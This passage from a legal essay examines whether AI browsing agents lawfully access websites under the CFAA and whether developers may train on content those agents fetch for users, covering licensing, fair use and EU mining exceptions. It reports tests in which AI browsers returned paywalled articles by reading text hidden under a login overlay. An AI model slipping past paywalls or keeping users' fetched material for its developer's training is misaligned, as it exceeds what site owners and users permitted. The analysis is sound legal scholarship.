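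The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court took access to mean entering the system. It held that the Assistant can't be the one who enters, because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Perplexity doesn't enter either, since it only receives screenshots and sends instructions, so the user is the one who enters. Amazon had argued that Perplexity was responsible because its servers directed the Assistant. The judges weren't persuaded, and they applied the principle that an ambiguous criminal statute should be read in the defendant's favour. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make its own customers criminals for helping Perplexity get in.

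The court said that the earlier panel in *Power Ventures* had assumed Power accessed Facebook and had focused on whether Power was authorised. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* adds that the facts also differed, because Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine.

At the hearing in June, according to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested a different analogy, in which "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in itself. He said much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

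Because of the route the screenshots take, Perplexity can receive a picture of every page the Assistant visits without having entered any of the sites. A developer could therefore fill a training set with subscriber-only articles without its computers ever connecting to a publisher's server. The ruling settles, on these facts, who entered the sites, but it doesn't address who may keep the content taken from them.

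The judges stressed that their ruling was narrow. They interpreted only "access", under the CFAA and its Californian counterpart, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs). A footnote added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. They also declined to say what would follow if a developer controlled its agent in a way that meant the developer itself was entering a site's servers. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the judges did not rule on authorisation, and that they were reviewing a temporary order made early in the case, so a trial could still go the other way.

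Ana's agent falls into this gap. It uses a browser in the cloud, so the newspaper's server communicates directly with the developer's computer, the arrangement Cooley considers riskier. If a court decided that the developer enters the site, it would then have to decide whether Ana's password was enough permission. Under *Power Ventures*, the newspaper would be in a much stronger position if it had told the developer to keep out.

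Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now alleges Perplexity told the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Amazon has yet to prove this, but the August ruling depends so heavily on the technical record that a serious error in that record could reopen the question.

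### Whose errand is the agent running?

It seems strange that a developer's rights should depend on where it runs its software. In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a commentary in the Harvard JOLT Digest, Wu (2026) proposes a different test, based on agency law, which governs people who act for others. Under this test, courts would presume that an agent following its user's directions has her right of access, whether it runs on her laptop or in the cloud. A site could rebut the presumption by showing that a particular access served the developer's own ends. In agency law, a person acting for another has authority only to do what the other asked and whatever is necessary or incidental to it.

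The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued for a similar rule on shared passwords since 2016. In Reason's *AI Agents and the CFAA*, he illustrates it with a business owner who gave an employee a house key to feed the owner's pets. The employee had permission to enter only for that purpose, and a court called it a trespass when the employee later used the key to go in for another reason.

Wu thinks Perplexity passes the test, because the district court found that Perplexity sent session data to its servers to carry out users' tasks. He doesn't consider training, but some training cases would be easy on his view. If Ana asks for one article and her agent opens forty more because the developer wants to train its models on them, the developer is acting for its own purposes.

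Ana's actual case is harder, because the agent opened only the article she wanted and the developer kept a copy. Wu writes that a developer is no longer carrying out the user's errand when its "use of the session" goes beyond what the user's command needs. A broad reading of that phrase could include storing the article for training. But Wu also requires the site to identify an access that served the developer, and the only access here served Ana. The narrower reading, which excludes storage, fits the statute better, since the CFAA punishes entering a computer and the training happens later, on the developer's own machines.

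Ana's opt-in doesn't obviously help the developer on the broader reading. Wu says that a user who asks for a purchase does not, "without more", agree to let the provider use her credentials for its own projects, and switching on a training setting might count as "more". But Ana can't pass on a right she doesn't have, and a subscription normally gives her only a right to read. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), a support company had used automated tools to download Oracle's materials for customers, although Oracle's terms banned the method. The Ninth Circuit held that this didn't break California's computer-access law, because what mattered was whether the company was authorised to take and use the information. That reasoning supports Ana's use of an agent to read the article, but gives much less support to a developer that wants to use the article in a way she couldn't have authorised.

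There is also some tension between Wu's test and *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which he relies on. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database for money hadn't broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database and his bad purpose didn't change that. Wu concludes that Ana's choice of tool shouldn't matter either, but he makes the developer's purpose decisive. He could reply that the sergeant had access of his own, whereas the developer only borrows Ana's. That distinction is fair, but it means the same request for the same page could be lawful or criminal depending on what the developer plans to do with the page. Wu answers that sites can examine the requests reaching their servers and get the rest of the evidence through disclosure in court, but the newspaper's server would receive an identical request whether Ana's training switch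 was on or off.

### Should a site be able to refuse agents?

Amazon thinks agents should identify themselves and stay off sites that don't want them, and says food delivery apps owe restaurants the same respect. In its request for reconsideration, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026), it complained that the August ruling weakened site owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents". The complaint has some merit, because site owners who can't tell agents from customers can't easily manage the risks.

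Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments published with McCarthy's post why the law shouldn't back a preference Amazon has stated so clearly. Site owners need some power to refuse access so they can fend off attacks, though Goldman expects them to claim more of that power than they should.

Publishers have a further reason to want this power. A newspaper can't see what a developer does with an article afterwards, so blocking the agent may be the only control it can enforce by itself. But blocking would also stop Ana from getting help with an article she has paid for. The newspaper's real objection is to the training, and the CFAA provides no way to admit an agent on the condition that its developer doesn't keep what the agent reads.

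Wu worries most that any large platform could create federal liability for a competitor just by objecting. He notes that Amazon's own "Buy for Me" feature makes purchases on other retailers' sites. The Ninth Circuit shared some of this concern. It wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice" and found Amazon's evidence of harm weak.

A newspaper might have a stronger CFAA claim than a shop, because its paywall closes off what it sells. Kerr observes that many retail accounts exist to track customers rather than to close off a private area, and doubts whether such a login is the kind of gate the CFAA protects.

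None of this helps Ana's brother. His email also sits behind her login, but the computer that stores it belongs to her mail provider, which admits or refuses agents for its own reasons. He would struggle to show $5,000 of losses from one message.

### What site terms can do

On 20 September 2026 Amazon began blocking Muse. Customers who sent the agent to shop there saw a notice saying that this violated Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". A contract applies most clearly to the people who accepted it. If the newspaper's terms banned AI agents, the paper could cancel Ana's subscription or sue her for breach. But Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that Amazon had closed the account of anyone using the Assistant, and few businesses would want to sue their customers.

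Terms can also be enforced against a company that has accepted them. The data firm hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles, and the Ninth Circuit sided with it on the CFAA. A district court later found, according to Ropes & Gray, that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

A developer that has never accepted the newspaper's terms is harder to hold liable. The newspaper might claim that the developer wrongly induced Ana to break her contract, interfered with the newspaper's servers or competed unfairly. Goldman recalls that in 2007 Ticketmaster won on several grounds against RMG, a company whose software helped brokers buy up scarce tickets, even though the brokers apparently operated the software themselves. The August ruling does not preclude claims like these.

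A term prohibiting training would fit the newspaper's complaint better than a ban on agents. But it would still apply first to Ana, who may have "agreed" to the training by leaving a default setting unchanged.

### AI browsers at the paywall

All this assumes that a paywall keeps out agents whose users haven't paid. Two journalists from Columbia University's Tow Center tested that assumption for CJR's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025). They asked Comet and OpenAI's Atlas for the full text of a 9,000-word, subscriber-only article in MIT Technology Review, and both browsers produced it. The ordinary ChatGPT and Perplexity chatbots responded that they couldn't, because the magazine had blocked the companies' crawlers.

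To the magazine's server, Atlas looked like a person using Chrome. The magazine's paywall was also only a pop-up that covered the article until the reader logged in. The server had already sent the full text to the browser, so an agent could read what a person couldn't see. Comet must have taken in more than an ordinary screenshot of the pop-up, which suggests that the Ninth Circuit's description of how it shops doesn't cover everything it does. The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg use a stronger method, holding the text back until their servers have checked the login.

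One article shows that this can happen, but not how often. OpenAI has since retired Atlas. It is also unclear whether reading text under an overlay violates the CFAA, since the publisher has asked for a login but its server has already sent the article to someone who hasn't logged in. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies do too.

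Atlas seemed to avoid the pages of publishers that were suing OpenAI, and looked for substitutes. Asked for a PCMag article, it pieced together a summary from tweets, syndicated copies and other coverage. Asked for a New York Times article, it instead summarised reports from four other outlets, three of which had licensed their content to OpenAI. So a developer can apparently make its agent treat publishers differently, and could in principle do the same when choosing what to train on.

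Stronger paywalls wouldn't change Ana's case, because she has a valid login and the newspaper's server would send her agent the article. CJR could not establish how much OpenAI learns from articles that users unlock this way. Even if a court accepted Wu's argument and found that the agent entered lawfully on Ana's behalf, the newspaper could still object to the copy the developer kept. In hiQ's case, the Ninth Circuit listed copyright infringement among the claims that remain when the CFAA doesn't apply.

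## Can a reader license someone else's work for training?

The newspaper's complaint about the copy the developer kept falls under copyright law. Ana's opt-in to training doesn't license that copy, even though she pays for the newspaper. The newspaper never gave her a right to have its articles copied for training, so she has no such right to pass on.

### What a licensee can pass on

American courts applied this rule to an early Emmylou Harris album. In 1969 the owners of the songs on *Gliding Bird* licensed Jay-Gee Record Company to reproduce them. Jay-Gee went bankrupt, and its trustee sold the master tape. The buyer passed its rights to Emus Records, which re-released the album in 1979 and argued that Jay-Gee's licences had come with the tape. In *Emmylou Harris v. Emus Records Corporation* (1984), the Ninth Circuit held that a licensee can't transfer a copyright licence without the owner's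 permission.

The judges reasoned that an owner who licenses a work, rather than selling the copyright, still has an interest in what happens to it, including any royalties. The owner can't keep track of the work if licensees hand it on without notice, and Harris had received no royalties from the new release. The newspaper is in a similar position, because it knows who subscribes but can't tell whose agent has supplied an article for training.

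The buyers owned the tapes, and the court let them keep the tapes. They could play them on their home stereos but not reproduce them. Ana is in much the same position with her brother's email, because she can keep the message but he normally owns the copyright.

The fact that the tapes had come from a bankruptcy sale did not help the defendants either. They owed $60,000, the ordinary maximum for six songs at the time, although the trial court had not specifically found that they infringed wilfully. A developer would therefore not be safe merely because it honestly relied on Ana's agreement.

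*Harris* applied the 1909 copyright statute, but the Ninth Circuit reached a similar result under the current 1976 statute in *Gardner v. Nike, Inc* (2002). Nike had given Sony an exclusive licence to use the cartoon character MC Teach, and the court held that Sony couldn't transfer the licence without Nike's consent. Scholars have criticised this decision because the 1976 statute counts an exclusive licence as a transfer of ownership. Even if they are right, that wouldn't help Ana, because the statute's definition excludes non-exclusive licences and her subscription gives her a non-exclusive licence at most. Under section 35 of the German Copyright Act, too, even someone with an exclusive right to use a work normally needs the author's consent to grant further rights.

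A copyright owner can allow a licensee to grant sublicences. IP Update reports that the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in New England, held that a licensee with an unrestricted right to grant sublicences can do so by implication, without express words. The owner must still grant that right, and a newspaper would be unlikely to include it in a subscription.

Ana can get help with what her licence does allow. Some American schools had a public licence to copy a maths curriculum for non-commercial use, and they paid Office Depot to photocopy it. The publisher sued because Office Depot was making a profit. In *Great Minds v. Office Depot, Inc* (2019), the Ninth Circuit ruled for Office Depot. It reasoned that a copy service doesn't become a licensee when it copies "strictly for the licensee's own permitted use" (quoted in FKKS's *Creative Interpretations of a Creative Commons License*).

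The developer can make a similar argument when its agent summarises an article for Ana, provided her subscription allows that kind of help, but not when it uses the article for training. If Office Depot had kept an extra copy of every workbook to develop its own curriculum, it would no longer have been copying strictly for the schools.

### Her words and other people's

Ana can license what she wrote herself, such as her questions to the agent, her notes about the illness and her letters to the hospital. But a conversation with an agent rarely contains only her own writing.

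Suppose a reader pastes a paragraph of an article into the chat and asks what a term means. She can license her question but not the paragraph. Email threads are worse because her reply often includes her brother's whole message. A developer that wanted to train only on her words would first have to separate them from other people's, and a single "your content" switch doesn't help it do that.

A document that Ana wrote with someone else may be easier to license. If she and her sister-in-law wrote a care plan together as a single work, they probably own it jointly. In American law, one co-owner can usually grant a non-exclusive licence without asking the other, but not an exclusive one, as Filewrapper's *"Exclusive" license from only one copyright co-owner really a nonexclusive license* (2008) explains. Ana could therefore license training on the parts her sister-in-law wrote.

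However, she should do it before the developer copies anything. According to Hughes Hubbard's *Licensing Rights in Jointly Owned Copyrights*, media companies used to obtain licences afterwards, but a decision called *Davis* made that much riskier. How the people wrote the document also matters, because if they merely put separate notes in a shared folder, each may own only their own notes. A valid licence for the care plan would settle the copyright question, but not whether Ana may disclose her brother's treatment.

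A client's file is more like the newspaper article. If a client sends Ana, a designer, a draft brochure, she can open it, edit it and probably use an agent to help, because the client wants the work done. But the client hasn't offered the brochure to the company behind the agent. Ana may also have a confidentiality agreement with the client, which she could break even if copyright law allowed the training.

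### What the user promises the developer

Developers deal with some of this risk by making users promise that they have the necessary rights. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover consumers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, Ana warrants that she has "all rights, licenses, and permissions needed to provide Input to our Services". OpenAI may use "Content", which includes both the Input she provides and the Output she gets back, to improve its services unless she opts out of training.

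It is unclear whether an article fetched by Ana's agent counts as Input under OpenAI's terms. Ana provided a request, and the agent found the article. The terms have another category, "Third Party Output", for material from other companies' services that reaches users through features such as browsing. This material remains subject to its own terms, and OpenAI disclaims responsibility for it. If the article belongs in that category, Ana has promised nothing about it and the newspaper's conditions still apply. If it is Input, she may have given a warranty for dozens of pages she never saw.

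Even then, it is unclear what she has promised. She may have the right to provide an article to a tool that explains it to her. Whether she also needs the right to have it used for training depends on how broadly a court interprets the word "needed". OpenAI's *Business terms* contain almost the same warranty, even though OpenAI promises in them not to use customers' content to improve its services. The warranty therefore seems designed to protect OpenAI whenever it handles other people's material, whether or not it trains on that material.

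OpenAI also collects promises from the companies that make apps for ChatGPT. Under OpenAI's *Plugin terms*, these companies warrant that they have the necessary rights, and OpenAI's agreement with the user governs what OpenAI may do with an app's responses in the user's conversations. If Ana connected an app built by a small mail company, OpenAI would have promises from Ana and the company, but none from her brother.

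A warranty is a promise between the parties to a contract, and it can decide which of them pays if the promise is false. Suppose the newspaper sued OpenAI for training on its article and won. OpenAI could then try to recover the money from Ana, but it would still have infringed the newspaper's copyright, because the newspaper never agreed to the training. Internet Cases' *IP warranty in the spotlight* describes a New York case between the parties to a warranty. Blake bought a sublicence for news and entertainment material from a company called Video Elephant, tried and failed to verify the rights the company had warranted, and sued it for breach of contract. The court let the case go forward.

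OpenAI would probably find it harder to recover money from Ana than Blake's case suggests. Its terms require only businesses and organisations to indemnify it, meaning to cover its losses from other people's claims. Against a consumer, it would have to rely on the warranty itself, and Ana could point out that OpenAI's own agent chose the pages. However, the terms limit what OpenAI can owe her to $100 or a year's payments, whichever is greater, and set no such limit on what she might owe OpenAI.

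OpenAI assigns to users its rights in Output, "if any", and excludes Third Party Output from the assignment. Ana's opt-in could be limited in the same way, so that she licenses only whatever rights she has in the material. She has no rights in the newspaper article that cover training.

### Old work from other jobs

In January 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI and the data company Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload real work from past and current jobs. The companies wanted the actual documents, spreadsheets, presentations and code, along with the original request, such as a manager's instructions. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, the work was meant to help train and evaluate models, but the internal document it quotes refers only to measuring the models' performance.

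OpenAI told the contractors to remove personal, proprietary and confidential information, and gave them a ChatGPT-based tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to help. Legal experts worried that this relied too much on each contractor to judge what was confidential.

Scrubbing also does little to change who owns the work. American law normally gives an employer the copyright in what its employees write as part of their jobs. If an analyst deletes every name and figure from a 40-page market report, the former employer will still own the remaining text. If "proprietary" covers anything the employer owns, an analyst who followed the instruction literally would have to delete the whole report. Some contractors will have owned their work or had permission to share it, but WIRED couldn't establish what warranties or checks OpenAI and Handshake used to confirm this.

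The contractors were at least better placed than Ana to notice the problem, because each of them picked a file, knew who had paid for the work, and uploaded it for an AI company's use. Ana's agent may open a client's file while she is doing something else.

A developer can avoid the ownership problem by buying data from the employer. To train its AI systems, Google offered $10 million for data from Spirit Airlines, which was in bankruptcy and had stopped flying. Spirit presumably owned much of what its staff had written for it, though the rule in *Harris* could still limit its sale of other companies' material. The flight attendants' union objected on privacy grounds, as Hong (2026) reported in *'Adding insult to injury'*. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers' Data. That Can't Fly*, pointed out that the sale agreement mentioned consumers' privacy but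 not employees'. They work for the privacy group EPIC, which supported the union in court.

In November the unions withdrew their objections after winning limits on the data and safeguards for removing identities, according to Law360's *Unions Drop Fight Over Spirit Data Sale To Google*. The employees had no copyright to bargain with, but unlike Ana's brother, they had a union and a court hearing at which to object.

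### Does leaving a page open give permission?

Owners can also give permission through their conduct. The best-known online example is *Blake A. Field v. Google Inc* (2006), decided by the federal trial court in Nevada. Field, a lawyer, wrote 51 works in three days, put them on his website and used his robots.txt file to invite search engines to crawl it. He knew that Google would offer users a stored copy of each page through a "Cached" link, and that he could prevent this with a short tag in the page's code. He left the tag out, hoping to make money from a lawsuit, and sued Google for $2.55 million.

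The court held that Field had given Google an implied licence, because he knew how Google would use the pages, knew how to stop it and chose not to. A court reached the same conclusion in a later case against Yahoo and Microsoft. Schwimmer Legal's *Search Engine 'Cache' Function Covered by Implied License* (2008) notes that the author in that case also knew about caching, and that the search engines had apparently copied the works from the author's own site.

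A developer could reasonably use these cases to argue that some open pages are licensed for training. If a site owner understands AI training, knows how to refuse GPTBot and deliberately lets it in, the owner may well have licensed OpenAI to train on the pages. Asking the owners of billions of pages one by one isn't practical, which was also part of Google's case. But that licence would come from the owner, so Ana's opt-in would add nothing to it.

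The argument is much weaker for someone who put up a page years ago and has never heard of AI agents, since silence is poor evidence of a choice the person didn't know about. It also fails if someone else posted the work without permission. It almost certainly fails for the page in Ana's third item. Even if letting agents in shows that they are welcome to visit, the owner who refuses GPTBot has objected to training, which is the use the developer now wants permission for.

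The paywalled article and the brother's email don't fit *Field* either, because the newspaper charges for access and the brother published nothing. He may have implicitly permitted Ana to print his email or have it translated, but he did nothing from which a developer could infer a licence for itself.

### Who makes the copy?

A developer might instead argue that Ana makes the copy. Cablevision, an American cable company, designed a video recorder that stored programmes on the company's servers instead of in the customer's home. FWRV's *Cablevision Decision Spotlights Digital Issues* explains that the system made a separate copy for each customer who pressed "record", so 1,000 people recording *The Wire* would produce 1,000 copies.

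Television companies sued, and Cablevision won in *The Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc* (2008). The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that Cablevision didn't directly infringe copyright by making these recordings, because its system made them automatically at the customer's request. Filewrapper's *Remote DVR system does not infringe content providers' copyrights* (2008) reports that the court compared the company to a shop owner who charges customers to use a photocopier.

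This reasoning could cover the copy that Ana's agent makes when she asks for the article. Her browser runs on the developer's computer, but Cablevision's recorder also ran on the company's own machines. The machine's location may therefore matter less in copyright law than in computer-access law.

The developer makes the training copy after Ana has her answer, by choosing which conversations to use, filtering them and copying the text into a dataset. *Field* involved a similar sequence. Google's crawler first copied each page into storage, and a user who later clicked the "Cached" link caused another copy. The court attributed only the second copy to the user. It didn't have to decide whether the first copy infringed, because Field hadn't challenged it.

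The developer could compare the training setting to a scheduled recording, because Ana gave an instruction in advance and the system carried it out. But unlike a Cablevision customer, who picked the programme and could watch the recording, Ana didn't pick the article for training, can't retrieve the training copy and may have left the switch at its default. If a court accepted the comparison, it could find that Ana was the infringer, and the developer might still be indirectly liable. Field hadn't raised that kind of liability, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cartoon Network LP v. CSC Holdings, Inc* describes the Cablevision ruling as one on direct infringement.

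Eric Goldman uses the Cablevision case to ask his students whether browsing the web infringes copyright and, if so, who is infringing. In his comments on McCarthy's post about Amazon and Perplexity, he wrote that courts are still unsure who takes the legally significant actions online. He expects courts to look more closely at what an agent's provider does, and thinks a provider that does enough could become the one legally responsible.

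The August ruling for Perplexity didn't decide any copyright question, but its description of the agent as the user's tool could count against developers who want to train on what the agent reads. If the agent is Ana's tool, the copy it fetches for her is her copy. A developer that later copies it into a training set is acting for itself, and needs either the newspaper's permission or a legal exception for training.

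## May a developer train on the work without a licence?

Fair use in the United States and the text and data mining exceptions in the European Union allow some copying without the copyright owner's permission. If one of them covers the developer's copy of the newspaper article, the developer doesn't need Ana's consent. Otherwise, her consent doesn't protect the developer from a claim by the newspaper, because she had no right to license the article. Her consent could still matter indirectly, because it is how the developer got the copy. A judge who accepts training on a book the developer bought might not accept training on an article obtained through someone else's subscription.

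### Two rulings in one week

American judges decide whether a use is fair by weighing four factors from section 107 of the Copyright Act:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work;
2. the nature of the work, since facts get less protection than fiction, and published work less than unpublished;
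3. how much of the work the copier took;
4. the effect on the market for the work or on its value.

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco applied these factors to the training of language models. Both found the training to be fair use, but they disagreed about pirated copies and market harm.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on the authors' books was highly transformative and a fair use. Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, cut them up and scanned them, which he held was fair use because it was replacing paper copies it owned with digital ones. But it had downloaded more than seven million other copies from pirate sites for a permanent digital library, and he held that keeping them there was not fair use, whatever Anthropic might later do with them. Anthropic eventually agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated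 books.

Alsup gave little weight to the authors' fear of competition from AI-written books. He compared it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many rival authors.

Meta had also downloaded books from pirate sites, after giving up on licensing them. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria declined to treat the downloads as a separate wrong, because Meta made them to train its models. He thought using pirate sites could still count against a developer, for instance if its downloads helped keep the sites running. He also rejected the comparison with schoolchildren, because no child can produce an endless stream of competing books. Chhabria expected that flooding the market with such books would make unlicensed training illegal in many cases. Meta won because the thirteen authors who sued had presented almost no evidence of this harm to the market.

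Neither judge would count the lost fee for a training licence as market harm, which matters a good deal to newspapers. Chhabria thought the argument for counting it was circular, because an owner always loses the fee for whatever use is in dispute.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out that both decisions depended on the evidence before each judge. A month earlier, the US Copyright Office had concluded that some training may be fair use and some may not.

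### The company that went through a subscriber

ROSS Intelligence, a start-up with a legal search engine, came closer to getting its material through a publisher's customer than Anthropic or Meta, neither of which got its books that way.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write "headnotes", short statements of the points of law in a judge's opinion. After Thomson Reuters refused ROSS a licence, ROSS hired LegalEase, a company that subscribed to Westlaw, to write training material. LegalEase produced about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with four to six passages from judges' opinions and grading the passages from great to irrelevant. Its writers based many of the questions on headnotes. ROSS then trained its program on the memos to recognize which passages answer a question well.

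In February 2025 the District of Delaware rejected ROSS's fair use defence for 2,243 headnotes. The law firm Klehr Harrison reports that the second and third factors favoured ROSS, the first and fourth favoured Thomson Reuters, and the court gave the fourth the most weight. The court recognised a possible market for licensing headnotes as AI training data. Four months later, Alsup and Chhabria refused to count harm to this kind of market.

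The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld that decision on 29 September 2026. It was the first American appeals ruling on fair use in AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. ROSS had used the headnotes for much the same purpose as Westlaw and hoped to compete with it directly.

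In April the same court had sided with UpCodes, an online service that republished building standards word for word. Sterne Kessler, another law firm, explains that UpCodes was telling people what the law is, and that the owner of the standards hadn't proved it was losing its market. ROSS lost even though its search engine showed users only passages from judges' opinions, never the headnotes. So a developer can't assume that training is fair just because the model never repeats the text.

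It is unclear how much of this applies to language models, because ROSS's search engine found existing passages and didn't write anything. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect pending suits to test the reasoning almost immediately. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) presents the view of the Copyright Alliance, which speaks for copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. If that criticism is right, the headnotes may not have deserved protection at all, though the same objection would be much weaker for a newspaper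 feature.

How ROSS got the headnotes is the most interesting part for Ana's case. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide...*, Thomson Reuters argued that going through LegalEase after a refusal was bad faith. On appeal, ROSS didn't dispute that LegalEase's copying counted as its own, so the judges didn't have to decide whether a subscriber's access can protect the company that ends up with the copies. LegalEase was also working for ROSS, whereas Ana isn't working for the developer and may not know she is supplying it with anything.

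### A subscriber's article in an American court

No court appears to have ruled on an article that reached a training set through a reader's own AI agent, so the rest of this section is inference from rulings about other copies.

The developer has a decent argument. Nobody pirated the article, because the newspaper's own server sent it to a paying reader. Under Chhabria's approach, a judge would look mainly at the purpose of the copy. Chhabria found Meta's training transformative even though its books came from pirate sites, so training on Ana's article should be easier to defend. One article also contributes very little to a model, and the developer doesn't want the model to recite it.

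Alsup's approach gives the developer only limited help. He approved the scans because Anthropic had bought the paper books itself, was free to keep them, and destroyed each one as it scanned it. A subscription like Ana's usually gives the reader no copy to keep, and the developer has paid for nothing. Alsup also assessed each kind of copying separately, so the copy the agent opened for Ana and the training could both be fair while a permanent store of subscribers' articles was not.

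The newspaper would probably rely most on the fourth factor. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) reports that rights holders and AI companies had made about 280 licensing deals by April 2026. OpenAI's deal with News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, was reportedly worth over $250 million. A developer that can collect the same articles through subscribers has less reason to pay for a licence.

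The developer wouldn't need many subscribers, either, because only one of an article's readers has to have training switched on. If 80% of users leave it on, as in the invented example earlier, the chance that at least one of five agent-using readers has it on is 1 − 0.2^5, or about 99.97%. Almost any article that a few agents open would therefore be available to the developer, though it would still have to keep the article and select it for training.

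Both California judges would reject a claim for lost training fees even if a market for licences exists, but the Delaware court accepted a version of that claim when the market was only potential. Until an appeals court settles the disagreement for language models, the result may depend on which judge hears the case.

A newspaper can also claim that it loses readers to the model. The New York Times warned in its complaint against OpenAI that AI summaries could "obviate the need" to pay for a newspaper, as Jurcys and Fenwick report. That concern doesn't apply to the summary Ana gets, because she has already paid. It applies better if the model later gives non-subscribers what it learned from her article. For daily news, the harm from training is probably small, since a model can't learn today's news from last year's articles. But a long guide to living with a particular illness stays useful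 for years, and a model trained on it might well replace it for some readers.

Her brother's email is a different sort of work because it is unpublished and has no market. The nearest precedent involves the novelist J. D. Salinger, whose correspondents gave his letters to university libraries. A biographer read them there and used them in a book. In *Salinger v. Random House* (1987), the Second Circuit held that this was unlikely to be fair use, largely because Salinger had never published the letters. The recipients had handed them over willingly, but that made no difference. Congress later added that being unpublished doesn't by itself rule out fair use.

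A judge today might find that the second fair use factor favours the brother and the fourth favours the developer. But the brother's real complaint would be that strangers had obtained his diagnosis, and the fair use factors measure that harm poorly.

### The suits against OpenAI

Judge Sidney Stein, in Manhattan, may be the next to rule on whether training a language model is fair use. In April 2025 a dozen similar cases against OpenAI were sent to his court, including the 2023 suits by the Times and the Authors Guild. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the fair use question without a trial, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from works without reproducing them. The publishers describe the training as unlicensed copying that leads to competing products.

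On 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, and he had not ruled when Hendrix wrote five days later. In *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, Williams (2026) also described the law as unsettled that month. The two leading complaints were filed before OpenAI released its browsing agents, so even a broad ruling may not cover copies like Ana's.

Politicians are divided as well. A bipartisan Senate bill from 2025 would make AI companies liable for training on works without the rights holders' explicit prior consent. The White House's recommendations of March 2026 instead endorsed the view that training is fair use and left the question to the courts. Ana's opt-in would not affect the newspaper's claim under either approach, because the bill would require consent from the newspaper itself and fair use requires no consent.

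### Whose access has to be lawful in Europe?

EU law has a list of specific exceptions to copyright rather than a general fair use test. The 2019 copyright directive added two exceptions for text and data mining, which means automated analysis of digital material to find patterns, trends and similar information.

Article 3 allows research organisations, and institutions such as libraries and museums, to copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Owners can't opt out or remove this right by contract. A company training a commercial model won't normally qualify.

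Article 4 allows anyone, including companies, to copy lawfully accessible works for mining and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires, unless the owner has reserved that use. For content publicly available online, the owner has to make the reservation in a machine-readable form. In other cases, a contract or a plain statement may be enough. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations (Lawenda, *Who sets the consent signal?*, 2026).

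Ana clearly has lawful access to the newspaper article. Article 4 doesn't specify whose access counts, so the developer could argue that hers is enough. That argument is difficult to make because lawmakers wrote in the directive's preamble that the exception should apply only where a work is "accessed lawfully by the beneficiary", and the beneficiary is whoever does the mining. Their example for Article 3 supports the same reading. When a university subscribes to a journal, the people attached to the university and covered by the subscription have lawful access. By that logic, Ana's subscription would cover the company behind her agent only if the newspaper's terms included it.

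The developer could reply that it accessed the article lawfully, because the newspaper's server sent it to the cloud browser at a subscriber's request. That reasonably describes the agent's visit, but it is less clear whether access gained for Ana's purposes is also lawful access for the developer's own mining. The preamble guides judges but does not bind them. A newspaper could reduce the doubt by banning AI training in its subscription terms. It could also add a machine-readable reservation, in case a judge regards paywalled articles as publicly available online.

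Access to the open page in Ana's third item is lawful because anyone may read it, but its owner refuses GPTBot. Lawenda counts a robots.txt file that blocks a named AI crawler from the whole site as an opt-out from training. If a court agrees, the opt-out should apply to OpenAI's mining of the page however OpenAI obtained it, including through Ana's agent, because under Article 4 the owner reserves a use of the work. However, site owners often don't hold the copyright in what they publish, so the refusal may not come from the copyright holder.

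Her brother probably hasn't reserved his rights, because few people think about data mining when they write to their sister. The developer would still need lawful access to his email. If he had written "please don't put this into any AI" at the top, that sentence might well count as a reservation. It wouldn't need to be machine-readable, because an email isn't publicly available online.

### Copies made for a customer

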